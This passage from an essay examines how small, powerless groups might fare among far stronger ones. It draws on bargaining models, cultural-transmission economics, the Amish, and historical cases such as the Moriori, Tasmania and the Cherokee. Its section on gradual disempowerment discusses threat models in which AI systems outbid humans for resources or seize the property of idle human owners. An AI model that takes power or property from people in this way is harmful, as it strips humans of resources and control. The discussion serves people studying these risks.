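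The timing of a bargain can also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that while people are still fairly poor, they may get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may take a lot of resources to satisfy, and it will be much harder to satisfy everyone. A minority that hopes to buy distant galaxies should therefore try to buy them early, though it would then have to rely for a very long time on the majority's promise to respect the sale.

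### Goods that many people value a little

Trade among the powerful might also help someone who has nothing to trade. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own copies. Acting alone, each person chooses copies. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards. In general, *N* people with equal resources gain from such an agreement if *N* × *m* is more than 1, where *m* is the value of the shared good relative to the private one.

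This partly answers Carlsmith's question. Agent A has no power and nobody shares its exact values, but if A also cares about flourishing civilisations, it is far better off once the others have made their deal. Carlsmith feared that bargaining would make many rulers no better than one, but in that case it helps A. A could still lose if it does not share the common values. For example, people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, when A would have preferred them to keep making copies of themselves. Forethought doubts that this would happen often enough to outweigh the benefits, because most people's values are not directly opposed.

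Each person in this example would do even better by making copies while everyone else created civilisations. Forethought considered voluntary contracts that might prevent this and found serious problems. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, and one that needs only 90% tempts people to let others sign. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax everyone to pay for shared goods. That solution is less attractive to a minority with unusual values, which might have to pay for things it does not care about while the goods it values go unfunded.

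### How many people should share power

If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them cares about what a particular minority values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) estimates how many powerholders would be best for reaching a near-best future. Its main model has three types of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings, which the model treats as the correct aim. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" are satiable and care mostly about nearby galaxies. In an auction of space, the easygoers buy what is near, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the rest. The value of the future in the model is the bodhisattvas' share of what those two groups own.

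Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With 100 powerholders chosen at random, the future has on average about 1% of its possible value, because there is probably no bodhisattva among them. The average rises to about 9% with 1,000 powerholders and about 43% with 10,000. It then levels off at 50%, since extra powerholders are as likely to be rivals as bodhisattvas.

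The true rates are very uncertain. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1–100% of those start with the right intuitions. Multiplying these gives anything from one bodhisattva in four people to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare, adding powerholders helps until there are between 100,000 and a million. If more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas make little difference.

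Other considerations change the best number of powerholders. Agreements to fund shared goods may need up to a million participants. Rulers also need equals who will argue with them if they are to think well about their values, but most of that benefit comes from increasing the number of rulers from one to between ten and a hundred. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy everything. If one such person could succeed alone, the best number in the main model is only about 10,000. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely and settles on a range of 10,000 to a million, adding that the best number is probably higher because the models leave out, among other things, the unfairness of concentrated power. Even a million powerholders would be only about one in every eight thousand people alive today, and nearly everyone else would be in the position of Carlsmith's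 agent A.

In the models, powerholders also differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do. Forethought admits that this assumption is a major limitation, especially for small groups, because people who seize power together are likely to be alike. They might all work for the same AI company, for instance. If 1,000 conspirators had only ten distinct outlooks between them, the 9% in the example above would fall to about 0.1%.

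## Keeping distinct values across generations

A minority that has bargained successfully for land, safety and exemptions can keep all three and still disappear if its children grow up with the majority's values. The children go to the majority's schools, marry into its families and stop speaking the old language, until nobody is left who wants what the bargain protects. A group can also keep its values but slowly become too poor or too unimportant to act on them.

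### Why small groups try harder

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model how values pass from parents to children. They assume "imperfect empathy", which means that parents want their children to do well but judge the children's lives by their own values. Parents therefore put effort into passing those values on. The effort succeeds with probability *d*. If it fails, the child copies somebody at random from the whole society. If the parents' group makes up a fraction *q* of that society, the child ends up with the parents' values with probability

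*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

Minority parents try harder than majority parents to pass on their values, because a child who copies a stranger will probably copy a member of the majority. In a simple version of the model, *d* = *v*(1 − *q*), where *d* is the parents' effort, *q* is their group's share of the population, and *v* measures how much they would mind their child adopting the other culture.

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of society and *v* is 0.5 for everyone. Minority parents pass on their values directly 45% of the time, and majority parents only 5%. About half of the minority's children leave, compared with 9.5% of the majority's, but the majority has nine times as many children. The minority's share therefore rises to 13.6% in the next generation and eventually to half. In general, the minority's share settles at its own *v* divided by the sum of the two groups' *v*. A minority would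 stay at 10% only if majority parents minded losing a child nine times as much as minority parents did.

Marrying within the group helps a minority keep its values, since two parents who share a trait can pass it on more easily. In the model in Bisin and Verdier's *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), members of minorities work harder than members of the majority to find partners from their own group and to raise children in its ways. The model predicts that the population will remain culturally mixed.

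This prediction depends on parents in small groups trying harder to pass on their values. If they gave up as their group shrank, it would vanish. The prediction also depends on majority children being willing to adopt the minority's values. If none did, the minority in the example would fall from 10% to about 5% in one generation, despite its parents' extra effort. Few small sects attract as many converts as the model requires.

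A study of Italy, summarised on the New York University research page *Culture and Institutions*, found that 75% of immigrants integrate into the majority culture within a generation. The study's model implies that integration would be slower if Italians were more tolerant, because immigrants in mixed marriages could use their own language more. Hostility can also make a minority more attached to its own culture. Bisin and Verdier (2026) survey work on such "oppositional" attitudes in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*.

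### Isolation, influence and numbers

Random copying is a crude model of social life because people mostly learn from those they know. In *The Role of Network Structure and Initial Group Norm Distributions*, Kohne, Gallagher and colleagues (2019) simulated how norms spread through networks of acquaintances. Each network had 2,000 people in two groups, with the smaller group making up 10% to 50% of the total. Everyone followed one of two norms. In the runs with the clearest results, 80% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group started with the majority's norm.

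People joined the network one at a time and formed two ties each, preferring those who already had many ties. The researchers varied how strongly people also preferred their own group, a tendency called homophily. Each person had a random threshold between 0 and 1 for adopting a norm. Someone with a threshold of 0.6 adopted a norm if at least 60% of their contacts followed it. The researchers ran 50 rounds in each of 3,000 networks.

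Small minorities were most likely to give up their norm when homophily was moderate. They kept it better when they had almost no ties to outsiders, as Kohne and colleagues say of the Amish. They also kept it better when everyone strongly preferred ties with the other group, because each of the few minority members then had a great many ties and became a hub, rather like a minority member who wins high office. Large minorities held out because their members met more people like themselves. Real groups sometimes seek this advantage by defining membership broadly.

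Isolation and influence both had drawbacks. In highly isolated networks, the potential for conflict between the groups, measured by ties between people with different norms, was almost twice as high. When minority members became hubs, their norm spread to the majority, but these members also picked up the majority's norm. Influence may therefore do more to preserve a minority's ideas than to keep the minority a distinct group.

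The simulation has no parents, births or deaths, and people give the same weight to every contact, inside or outside their group. It shows how isolation could protect a norm but not whether a real community can keep it up for generations.

### The Amish

The Amish have kept distinct values for about three centuries in North America. They are Christians of Swiss and German descent who baptise people only when they are old enough to choose. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in 33 American states and three Canadian provinces in June 2026. That is about one person in 900 in the two countries. The estimate covers only groups that travel by horse and buggy.

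Amish children usually leave school after eighth grade, at about 14, and most attend small schools run by their own communities. They then learn farming, a trade or housekeeping from adults they know. Most congregations forbid members to own cars or connect their homes to the public electricity grid. The Amish speak a German dialect at home and marry within the church, and many communities shun baptised members who leave. These customs limit contact with outsiders and make leaving harder, though the Amish still trade with their neighbours and hire them as drivers.

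At least 85% of Amish children join the church as young adults. A child who copied a random North American would almost never become Amish, so *q* in Bisin and Verdier's formula is very small and *d* must account for nearly all of this retention.

Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, and a court fined three Amish fathers $5 each for keeping their 14- and 15-year-olds at home after eighth grade. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the fines violated the families' freedom of religion. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that high school would expose the children to worldly values at a crucial age and endanger the community's survival. He thought the state had little to gain from another year or two of schooling for young people whose community trained them to work and supported its own members.

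Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had not asked most of the children what they wanted. A child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut would need more schooling. A minority's autonomy can therefore conflict with that of its members, because the arrangements that help the group last also limit what its children can become.

EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists other exemptions, including from the military draft and from both paying into and collecting Social Security, the public pension scheme. The majority could have enforced military service, pension contributions and two more years of school. The Amish refuse to fight, so their safety depends on a state that tolerates them and protects them from everyone else. The majority has also given up little by tolerating them, because there are so few of them.

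This may become a larger burden as the Amish population grows. Elizabethtown College says that the population doubles about every 20 years, but its figures imply slower growth. The population grew from 318,390 in 2017 to 421,200 in 2026, or about 3.2% a year, which would double it in 22 years. In the latest year it grew by 10,245, or 2.5%, which would double it in 28. The table projects the population at each rate.

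| Growth rate | 2051 | 2076 | 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year (2.5%) | 0.8 million | 1.4 million | 4.9 million |
| Average since 2017 (3.2%) | 0.9 million | 2.0 million | 9.4 million |
| Doubling every 20 years (3.5%) | 1.0 million | 2.4 million | 13.5 million |

Small changes in family size or retention would greatly change the last column, so it is not a forecast. But a state that excuses one person in 900 from military service and public pensions might reconsider if it had to excuse one in 40.

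Almost all of this growth comes from births, as very few outsiders join. With five children per couple and 85% of them staying, each pair of parents leaves 4.25 Amish adults, so the population roughly doubles every generation. With two children per couple, the same retention rate would shrink the population by 15% a generation. With five, the Amish could lose up to 60% of their children without shrinking. Their survival therefore depends on having large families as well as on passing on their values.

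### When institutions stop needing people

The Amish lead separate lives, but they still farm, build and pay most kinds of taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen to people if no institution needed their work, and argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

On this view, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AIs did the work, people would lose their wages and then much of their power as consumers. They could no longer usefully strike or refuse orders. They could still vote, but a government would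 lose less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues see a partial precedent in rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They also expect competition to help drive the change. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools, larger audiences and closer contact with other tribes than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy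 and raw materials.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that a declining need for people simultaneously weakens all the institutions that people often expect to correct one another. If the economy stopped serving people, for example, they might expect the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. The tax would also give a government that used to depend on its citizens' taxes control over their income.

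*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more damaging criticism, arguing that if AIs do what their owners want, gradual change is much more likely to concentrate power in a few human hands than to disempower everyone. Even without wages, some humans would still own capital, and AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AIs earned wages, competition between easily copied workers might push pay down to the cost of running the AIs, or governments could tax the wages. People with money would also still decide which films, companions and ideas made a profit. With honest AI advisers, the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies would see the danger coming and could agree to prevent it.

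This is not much comfort for most people, who would still be a minority that the powerful did not need, though the powerful would be human. The argument also assumes that legal owners remain in control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends them. But kings lost that power through conflict rather than gradual drift. Parliament's supporters fought Charles I and beheaded him, and later kings knew it. The history of the monarchy supports the fear of open conflict at least as well as the fear of slow decline.

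*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) also argues that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. These scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when depositors who fear a bank failure withdraw their money and cause one. Fear of losing power to AI could lead to mass movements, bans or violence well before AIs made people unnecessary. Such opposition might halt the loss of human power or do great damage. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that protest works less well against automated police and armies, opposition would have to come early to succeed.

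### Losing power peacefully

Barnett accepts that humans may lose most of their relative power but doesn't think this has to be a disaster. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful kind, humans end up with a small share of wealth, prestige and authority but keep their legal rights and live well among AIs. Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs stole human wealth or heated the atmosphere until humans died.

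Barnett compares humans to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance, but many stayed rich or became richer by investing in industry, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. One critic replied that the aristocrats lost their dominance because other people earned wages and profits. AIs might earn only enough to keep running, and humans would then keep most of the wealth. That would make humans safer than Barnett's comparison suggests, as long as the AIs kept accepting those terms.

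Barnett and Kulveit and colleagues describe rather similar futures. Kulveit and colleagues would regard even a comfortable version as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most of the world's resources. Barnett minds this less, since he thinks advanced AIs may have rich mental lives and worthwhile goals. They also disagree about whether the comfortable version would last. Barnett relies on rights that survive the loss of power, but Kulveit and colleagues think people have kept such rights largely because states needed their citizens.

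### Who would own the capital

Hanson's human retirees live on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel ask what would happen if everyone had to live that way. They focus on how humans would divide their property and set aside whether AIs would respect it.

Capital is everything productive except labour, such as machines and buildings. At present it needs workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise. In developed countries, capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income. If robots could do every job, more capital would no longer need more workers, so its returns would not fall and its share of income would rise towards 100%.

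People would then be rich or poor according to what they owned. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorest half have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated industry. The gap would also widen, because the rich save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers. If two families started with equal fortunes that grew at 20% and 25% a year, one would be nearly eight times as rich as the other after 50 years.

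Trammell and Patel conclude that the future will belong to those who start rich, save the most and invest for long-term growth. High birthrates won't help, because a larger family divides its inheritance among more children. The Amish could therefore become a much larger part of the population while their share of wealth fell. Trammell and Patel think the future could belong to groups with high birthrates if governments permanently capped inequality.

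To limit inequality, they recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that investors can't avoid it by moving their money. They think this tax would be easier to justify than today's taxes, since nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work. They also doubt that people must be economically useful to keep political power. Those in power may have to listen to people who can cause enough destruction, even if those people produce nothing. This answers part of Kulveit's argument, but a democracy that depended on its citizens' capacity for destruction would be dangerous to live in.

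In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the claims that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global capital tax is essentially the only remedy. He separates several questions that are easy to confuse, including how readily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax on capital. Wear matters because owners need part of the income from their machines to replace them. If robots bring in 100 a year and replacing worn-out ones costs 60, the owners have 40 left to live on.

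Trammell has since questioned the standard argument about wages himself. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", so a machine cannot supply them even if it can do everything a person can. Someone who wants to hear a human sing will not accept a robot with the same voice. If rich people spent enough on such goods, labour could keep a substantial share of income. But this would help the minority only if the rich were humans, or AIs that also wanted human-intrinsic goods.

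In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often depend on unstated key assumptions that may be false. An important one here is that humans can keep owning property among far more capable AIs. If AIs could seize the property of idle owners, it would not matter how well those owners had invested.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose property is secure and the economy grows by 20% a year for 20 years, from 100 to about 3,834. Humans start with all the income. If their share falls to 10%, they receive about 383, nearly four times as much as before. They break even at about 2.6%. At this growth rate, human income keeps rising as long as the human share shrinks by less than a sixth each year.

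This calculation assumes that prices stay the same. AI could make many things cheap, but it cannot make more land, and AIs might want the same land and energy that people use for food and housing. Suppose these necessities cost humans 10 at the start, a tenth of their income. The table shows what they would have left after buying the same necessities 20 years later, if other prices did not change.

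| Human share of income | Human income | Left over if necessities cost 10 times as much | Left over if their price rises as fast as the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,917 | 1,817 | 1,534 |
| 10% | 383 | 283 | 0 |
| 5% | 192 | 92 | 192 short |
| 1% | 38 | 62 short | 345 short |

With a 5% share, people have almost twice their old income but can afford only half of the food and housing they used to buy. Let *n* be the fraction of income that necessities took at the start, *P* the number of times their price has multiplied, *G* the number of times the economy has multiplied, and *s* the human share. People can afford the same necessities if

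*nP* ≤ *sG*

If the price rises exactly as fast as the economy, *P* and *G* cancel out. However rich the world becomes, people then need a share at least as large as the fraction they used to spend on necessities.

Such prices may be a long way off. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with little sign that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100% only when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If that happened while the economy grew as in the example, the income from natural resources would multiply by 767. Tenants would be ruined, but anyone who owned land could live very well by leasing out a small part of it. Trammell and Patel note that more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana can currently be bought for the price of a median American house.

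Owning land would protect a stable minority better than a growing one. The Amish started 43 new settlements in the past year, and Elizabethtown College lists fertile, reasonably priced farmland among the reasons they start them. If they could no longer afford more land, they would have to divide what they had. With five children per couple and 85% of them staying Amish, an 80-acre farm would shrink to about 38 acres per household after one generation and 8 after three. More of the Amish would then have to live by trades such as furniture-making, and would depend on customers who still cared that a person made their furniture.

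## What the historical record shows

The Amish are easy to study because they still exist. Minorities destroyed by their neighbours leave few records and nobody to interview, so surviving minorities are a biased sample of all those that were at risk. Suppose a hundred small groups each face a 2% risk of destruction every five years, and which ones are destroyed depends only on luck. After 300 years, about thirty are left. An observer might notice that all thirty traded with their neighbours and stayed out of politics, and conclude that these habits had saved them, even though the seventy lost groups had done the same.

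Examples of minorities that survived are not enough to establish what protects weaker groups. That also requires knowing how many groups were at risk, how often stronger groups attacked them, and whether attacks were rarer where the supposed protection was present.

### How often neighbouring groups fight

Much research on ethnic violence has the opposite bias, because it starts from places where people fought. James Fearon and David Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, also counted the occasions when groups did not fight. They estimated how many pairs of ethnic groups in sub-Saharan Africa were in a position to fight each other between about 1960 and 1979, and counted each pair once for every year. They found about 20 outbreaks of violence in roughly 38,000 opportunities, or one in every 1,900. Civil wars were more common, but there were still fewer than three per thousand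 opportunities.

Even such a low rate adds up over time. A group with five neighbours, each with a one in 1,900 chance of fighting it in any year, would have about a 23% chance of fighting at least one of them in a century. The count also misses groups that gave up their land under threat, as the bargaining model predicts very weak groups will.

Fearon and Laitin explain the peace with a game in which people meet in random pairs and can cheat each other. Everyone knows who in their own group is honest but cannot tell outsiders apart, so a victim cannot identify a culprit from the other group. Two arrangements can still keep people honest. In one, the victim's group ignores the offence and trusts the culprit's group to punish its own member. In the other, the victim's group retaliates against all outsiders, and everyone behaves well for fear of starting a spiral of revenge.

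Fear of a spiral does little to protect a very small group. If a minority makes up 1% of the population and people meet at random, its members deal with outsiders in 99 of every 100 meetings, while members of the majority deal with the minority in only one. If relations broke down, the minority would lose nearly all its business and the majority almost none. So the minority has a strong reason to punish its own offenders, but the majority has little reason to punish anyone who cheats the minority.

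### Group size and a share of government

Small groups also have less access to government. Hector Galindo-Silva's *Ethnic Groups' Access to State Power and Group Size* (2026) covers 575 ethnic groups in 181 countries from 1946 to 2021. Nearly 60% of the groups spent some time outside central government, and more than 35% faced active discrimination. Among groups that did not already dominate the government, those with about 40% of the population had the best access and were roughly 30 percentage points more likely to share power than groups with 10% or 80%. By the study's simplest equation, a group with 1% would be about 47 points less likely to share power than one with 40%.

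Galindo-Silva argues that rulers compare the danger of excluding a group with the cost of sharing government money with it. Suppose the rulers' better organisation helps them in a fight as much as extra members equal to half the population would. Suppose also that a revolt destroys a share of the budget equal to 0.6 times the excluded group's share of the population. Compared with sharing power, excluding a group that makes up 1% of the population would then make each ruler 0.3% poorer, and excluding a group of 40% would make each about 7% poorer. Excluding a group of 80% would make each ruler 21% richer, because a few rulers could keep money they would otherwise share with most of the population.

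In these equations, rulers still lose slightly by excluding a tiny group, although Galindo-Silva says rulers prefer to exclude such groups. The loss is so small that a mild prejudice would outweigh it.

Very large groups have less access to government only in countries with a history of open competition for office. Elsewhere, access keeps rising with group size. Small groups have little access in either kind of country. The data omit many of the smallest groups, because they include a group only if someone claims to represent it in national politics or it faces systematic discrimination. A group excluded from government can also live well, as the Amish do.

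### Toleration that lasted while it paid

Historians can count both the Jewish communities at risk in medieval and early modern Europe and the attacks on them. In 1084 the Bishop of Speyer invited Jews to settle because he thought they would bring his town glory. Other rulers wanted their loans and the taxes on their profits. Rulers therefore protected them, but borrowers could see that part of the interest they paid went to the king.

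Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks* (2017), tested what happened to this arrangement when harvests were poor. They combined records from 936 cities between 1100 and 1800 with summer temperatures estimated from tree rings and other evidence. The records include 1,366 persecutions, of which 821 were expulsions and 545 were other violent attacks. In a typical five-year period, a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of persecution. At that rate, about one community in three would suffer at least one persecution in a century.

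When the previous five years had been about a third of a degree colder than usual, the chance of persecution rose to between 3% and 3.5%. Hostility to Jews cannot change the weather, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a link between persecution and poverty would be. Future temperatures had no effect, as expected. But without the expulsions of all Jews from Spain and Portugal in the 1490s, the chance rises only to about 2.5%. With yearly data, the effect is not statistically clear after accounting for differences between cities and between years.

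Cold weather increased persecution of Jews about twice as much in regions with weak states. France readmitted its Jews in 1315 to lend money and raise revenue for the crown, and several disastrous harvests followed. In 1320, bands of peasants known as the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then killed Jews across the south. The king protected Jews where he could, but his authority did not reach far enough. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that Jews were safer where rulers faced more constitutional limits or where the law protected capital better.

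After about 1600, cold weather no longer made persecution more likely. Stronger states and better-connected grain markets may partly explain this. But many western cities had already expelled their Jews by then, and cities without Jews drop out of the data, so some of the change may reflect earlier persecution.

Johnson and Koyama, in *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity*, call the older arrangement conditional toleration. From 1462, Frankfurt confined its Jews to a single street about twelve feet wide. They had to wear a yellow ring and could not leave the street at night. They paid the city, and in return they had their own leaders and laws and a monopoly on certain kinds of lending. The registered population grew from 260 in 1543 to 2,700 in 1613, and the following year the city temporarily expelled all its Jews.

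This toleration protected groups more than individuals. In Barcelona in 1280, a Jewish court sentenced a youth to death for criticising Judaism, and the Christian state carried out the sentence. A Christian who converted to Judaism risked punishment as a heretic. The separation helped Jewish leaders preserve their religion, but it left the whole community's safety dependent on a ruler who might one day prefer seizing their money to keeping them as taxpayers.

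Johnson and Koyama argue that religious freedom spread when rulers built states strong enough to tax and judge everyone by the same rules. The change made minorities safer but could erode their autonomy. In 1782 the Habsburg emperor Joseph II gave Jews civic rights and abolished a special tax on them. He also made them attend secular schools and learn German, reduced the powers of their courts and later forced them to adopt family names. Johnson and Koyama acknowledge that the same growth of state power also made Nazi Germany possible.

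### Tasmania

Assadi points out that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors seized all the property of the people they conquered. These conquerors ruled large populations whose taxes and labour they wanted. In Tasmania, by contrast, British colonists wanted grassland for sheep and did not need the people who lived there.

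By 1830 the island had more than 20,000 colonists. In his thesis, the historian Nicholas Clements dates the Black War to 1824–1831. The Conversation's *Noted works*, a review of his later book, gives his estimate that about 1,000 Aboriginal people had lived in the war zone and that colonists killed more than 600 of them.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which a stronger group clearly served its own interests by taking everything. He describes a brief colonial war against people so isolated that they had lost most of their technology, and says the colonists could not have negotiated because the Tasmanians had no authorities. Historians' work supports his view of Tasmania as the most plausible case better than his claim that negotiation was impossible.

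The colonists won the war in Tasmania only after years of fighting and many deaths on their own side. Green Left's *Tasmania's Black War* reports that Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830, and that 223 colonists died in the war. Violence by frontiersmen against Aboriginal women and children seems to have been the war's main immediate trigger. Historians estimate that about ten Aboriginal people died for every colonist across Australia's frontiers. In Tasmania the ratio was below three to one, according to a historian quoted in So That We Remember's *December Fourteen*.

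The government declared martial law in 1828 and later sent 2,200 men across the settled districts in a line to drive out the Aboriginal people. This operation, the Black Line, lasted seven weeks and failed. Right Now's *Reconciliation in Tasmania* credits the end of the fighting to George Augustus Robinson, a missionary-minded envoy, and the Aboriginal emissaries who travelled with him. They persuaded the remaining groups to surrender, and about 200 survivors went into exile on Flinders Island.

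Robinson's success is evidence against the claim that nobody could negotiate. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the two sides made something like a treaty. In the 1840s, eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their homelands under an agreement and had kept their side of it. A reviewer in Australian Book Review found this part of Reynolds's case harder to prove than the rest, and no record of the exact terms exists. Another reviewer there was convinced that the government had promised to let the exiles return to their lands and had broken that promise.

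If Reynolds is right, Tasmania is an example of the commitment problem. By fighting, a very small group did the colony enough harm that it offered terms. Once the group had stopped fighting and left for an island, it could no longer punish the colony for breaking those terms. Many of the exiles died there, though Reynolds does not attribute the deaths to neglect. The Tasmanian Aboriginal people did not die out, as Assadi suggests. They have thousands of living descendants, many through Aboriginal women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

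The British formally regarded Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown, but the law gave them little help. Colonists disagreed about the war. Inside Story's review of Reynolds's work notes that some protested against it as brutal and immoral, while Robinson's "friendly mission" eased many consciences. That mission removed the Aboriginal people more completely than the Black Line had. Moral concern thus seems to have changed the colony's methods without stopping it from taking the land.

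Assadi expects humans to fare better than ants among stronger beings, partly because humans and AIs will be able to talk to each other. The Tasmanians could talk to the colonists and probably reached an agreement with them, but had no way to enforce it.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, tried to bargain without fighting. According to tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku had forbidden killing, and men settled quarrels with duels that stopped at first blood. In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a European ship. They had guns and had lost land in wars on the mainland.

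The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, outnumbered the newcomers but had less power. The historian Michael King describes in *Moriori* (1989) a council at which some of the younger men wanted to fight. The elders insisted on Nunuku's law, and the council chose to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers instead took the islands by force, killing more than 200 people and enslaving the others. By 1862 only about a hundred Moriori were left.

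In the bargaining model, the Moriori had reduced *c_B*, what the majority would lose by fighting, almost to zero by refusing to fight. The invaders gained more by taking everything, including the islanders' labour, than by accepting the share they were offered. They had a reason to keep some of the islanders alive as workers, but no reason to leave them free. The Moriori norm against killing did not restrain the invaders. The Amish also refuse to fight, but they live under a state that punishes anyone who attacks them.

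No court had authority over both peoples in 1835. British law reached the islands a few years later. In 1862 Moriori elders petitioned the governor for their freedom and land, and the following year a magistrate proclaimed an end to slavery. But in 1870 a land court awarded more than 97% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, largely because they had conquered it before Britain claimed sovereignty over New Zealand. A shared legal system that arrives after a conquest may protect the conqueror's property. The Moriori still survived as a people, and in 2021 New Zealand's Parliament passed a law to settle their claims against the Crown.

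### The Cherokee

In 1830 about 16,000 Cherokee lived in the south-eastern United States, and the country's population was nearly 13 million. Treaties with the federal government formally protected them, and they had a written constitution and a newspaper. They traded with their neighbours, and some owned plantations worked by enslaved people. Cherokee soldiers had fought alongside Andrew Jackson in 1814, but as president he supported a law to move the Cherokee and other Native nations west of the Mississippi.

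Many Americans opposed Indian removal. Missionaries campaigned against it, women organised petitions, and the Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Jackson did not enforce it, and the state gave the land to its white citizens by lottery.

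In 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a treaty that exchanged the tribe's homeland for money and land in what is now Oklahoma. The elected chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. About 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up the Cherokee in 1838. Perhaps 4,000 Cherokee died in the camps and on the journey.

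Assadi doubts that this served American interests. He argues that Jackson abandoned the successful policy of Thomas Jefferson, who had hoped that Native Americans would take up intensive farming and then need less land. Assadi attributes the change to racist ideology and to the government's lack of police to keep white intruders out. He also argues that the distrust that followed the broken treaties worsened the country's expensive wars with other nations.

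The contrast between the two presidents is overstated. In 1802, under Jefferson, the federal government had already promised Georgia that it would acquire the Native American land within the state's borders as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. Jefferson's policy was also meant to free most of the land for white settlers. When the Cherokee became prosperous farmers, they refused to sell any more land. They had more to lose because they had been useful and maintained good relations, but Georgia still had no reason to want them there.

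A shortage of police is also only a partial explanation, since the government found thousands of men for the removal. Many were local volunteers, though, and might have refused to evict their own neighbours. In Georgia, the president could more easily find people to carry out a popular policy than to enforce an unpopular court ruling.

It is hard to tell how much the Cherokee precedent added to later wars. The Second Seminole War, one of the most expensive, supports Assadi's view that removal itself was costly. But it began in December 1835, more than two years before the army removed the Cherokee, and the Seminole were resisting their own removal.

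Some citizens gained from the removals even if the country as a whole lost. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020), a history of the removals, describes how southern planters acquired land for cotton, northern investors financed the speculation, and the federal government paid for the soldiers. Fearon's theory of war sets aside situations like this, in which those who profit do not bear the costs. The slave states also had extra seats in the House because the Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people towards representation. Without those seats, the removal bill would probably have failed.

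The Cherokee lost their homeland but kept their identity and rebuilt their government in the west. The Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens, and another Cherokee community descends largely from people in North Carolina who avoided removal.

### The Holocaust

The Georgians wanted something that the Cherokee owned, whereas Nazi Germany pursued the murder of Europe's Jews even when it interfered with its war effort. In November 1941 an official in occupied Latvia asked whether to spare skilled Jewish workers whom the army needed. His ministry replied in December that economic considerations should play no part. In November 1943 the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district within a few days, many of whom had been producing goods for the German forces.

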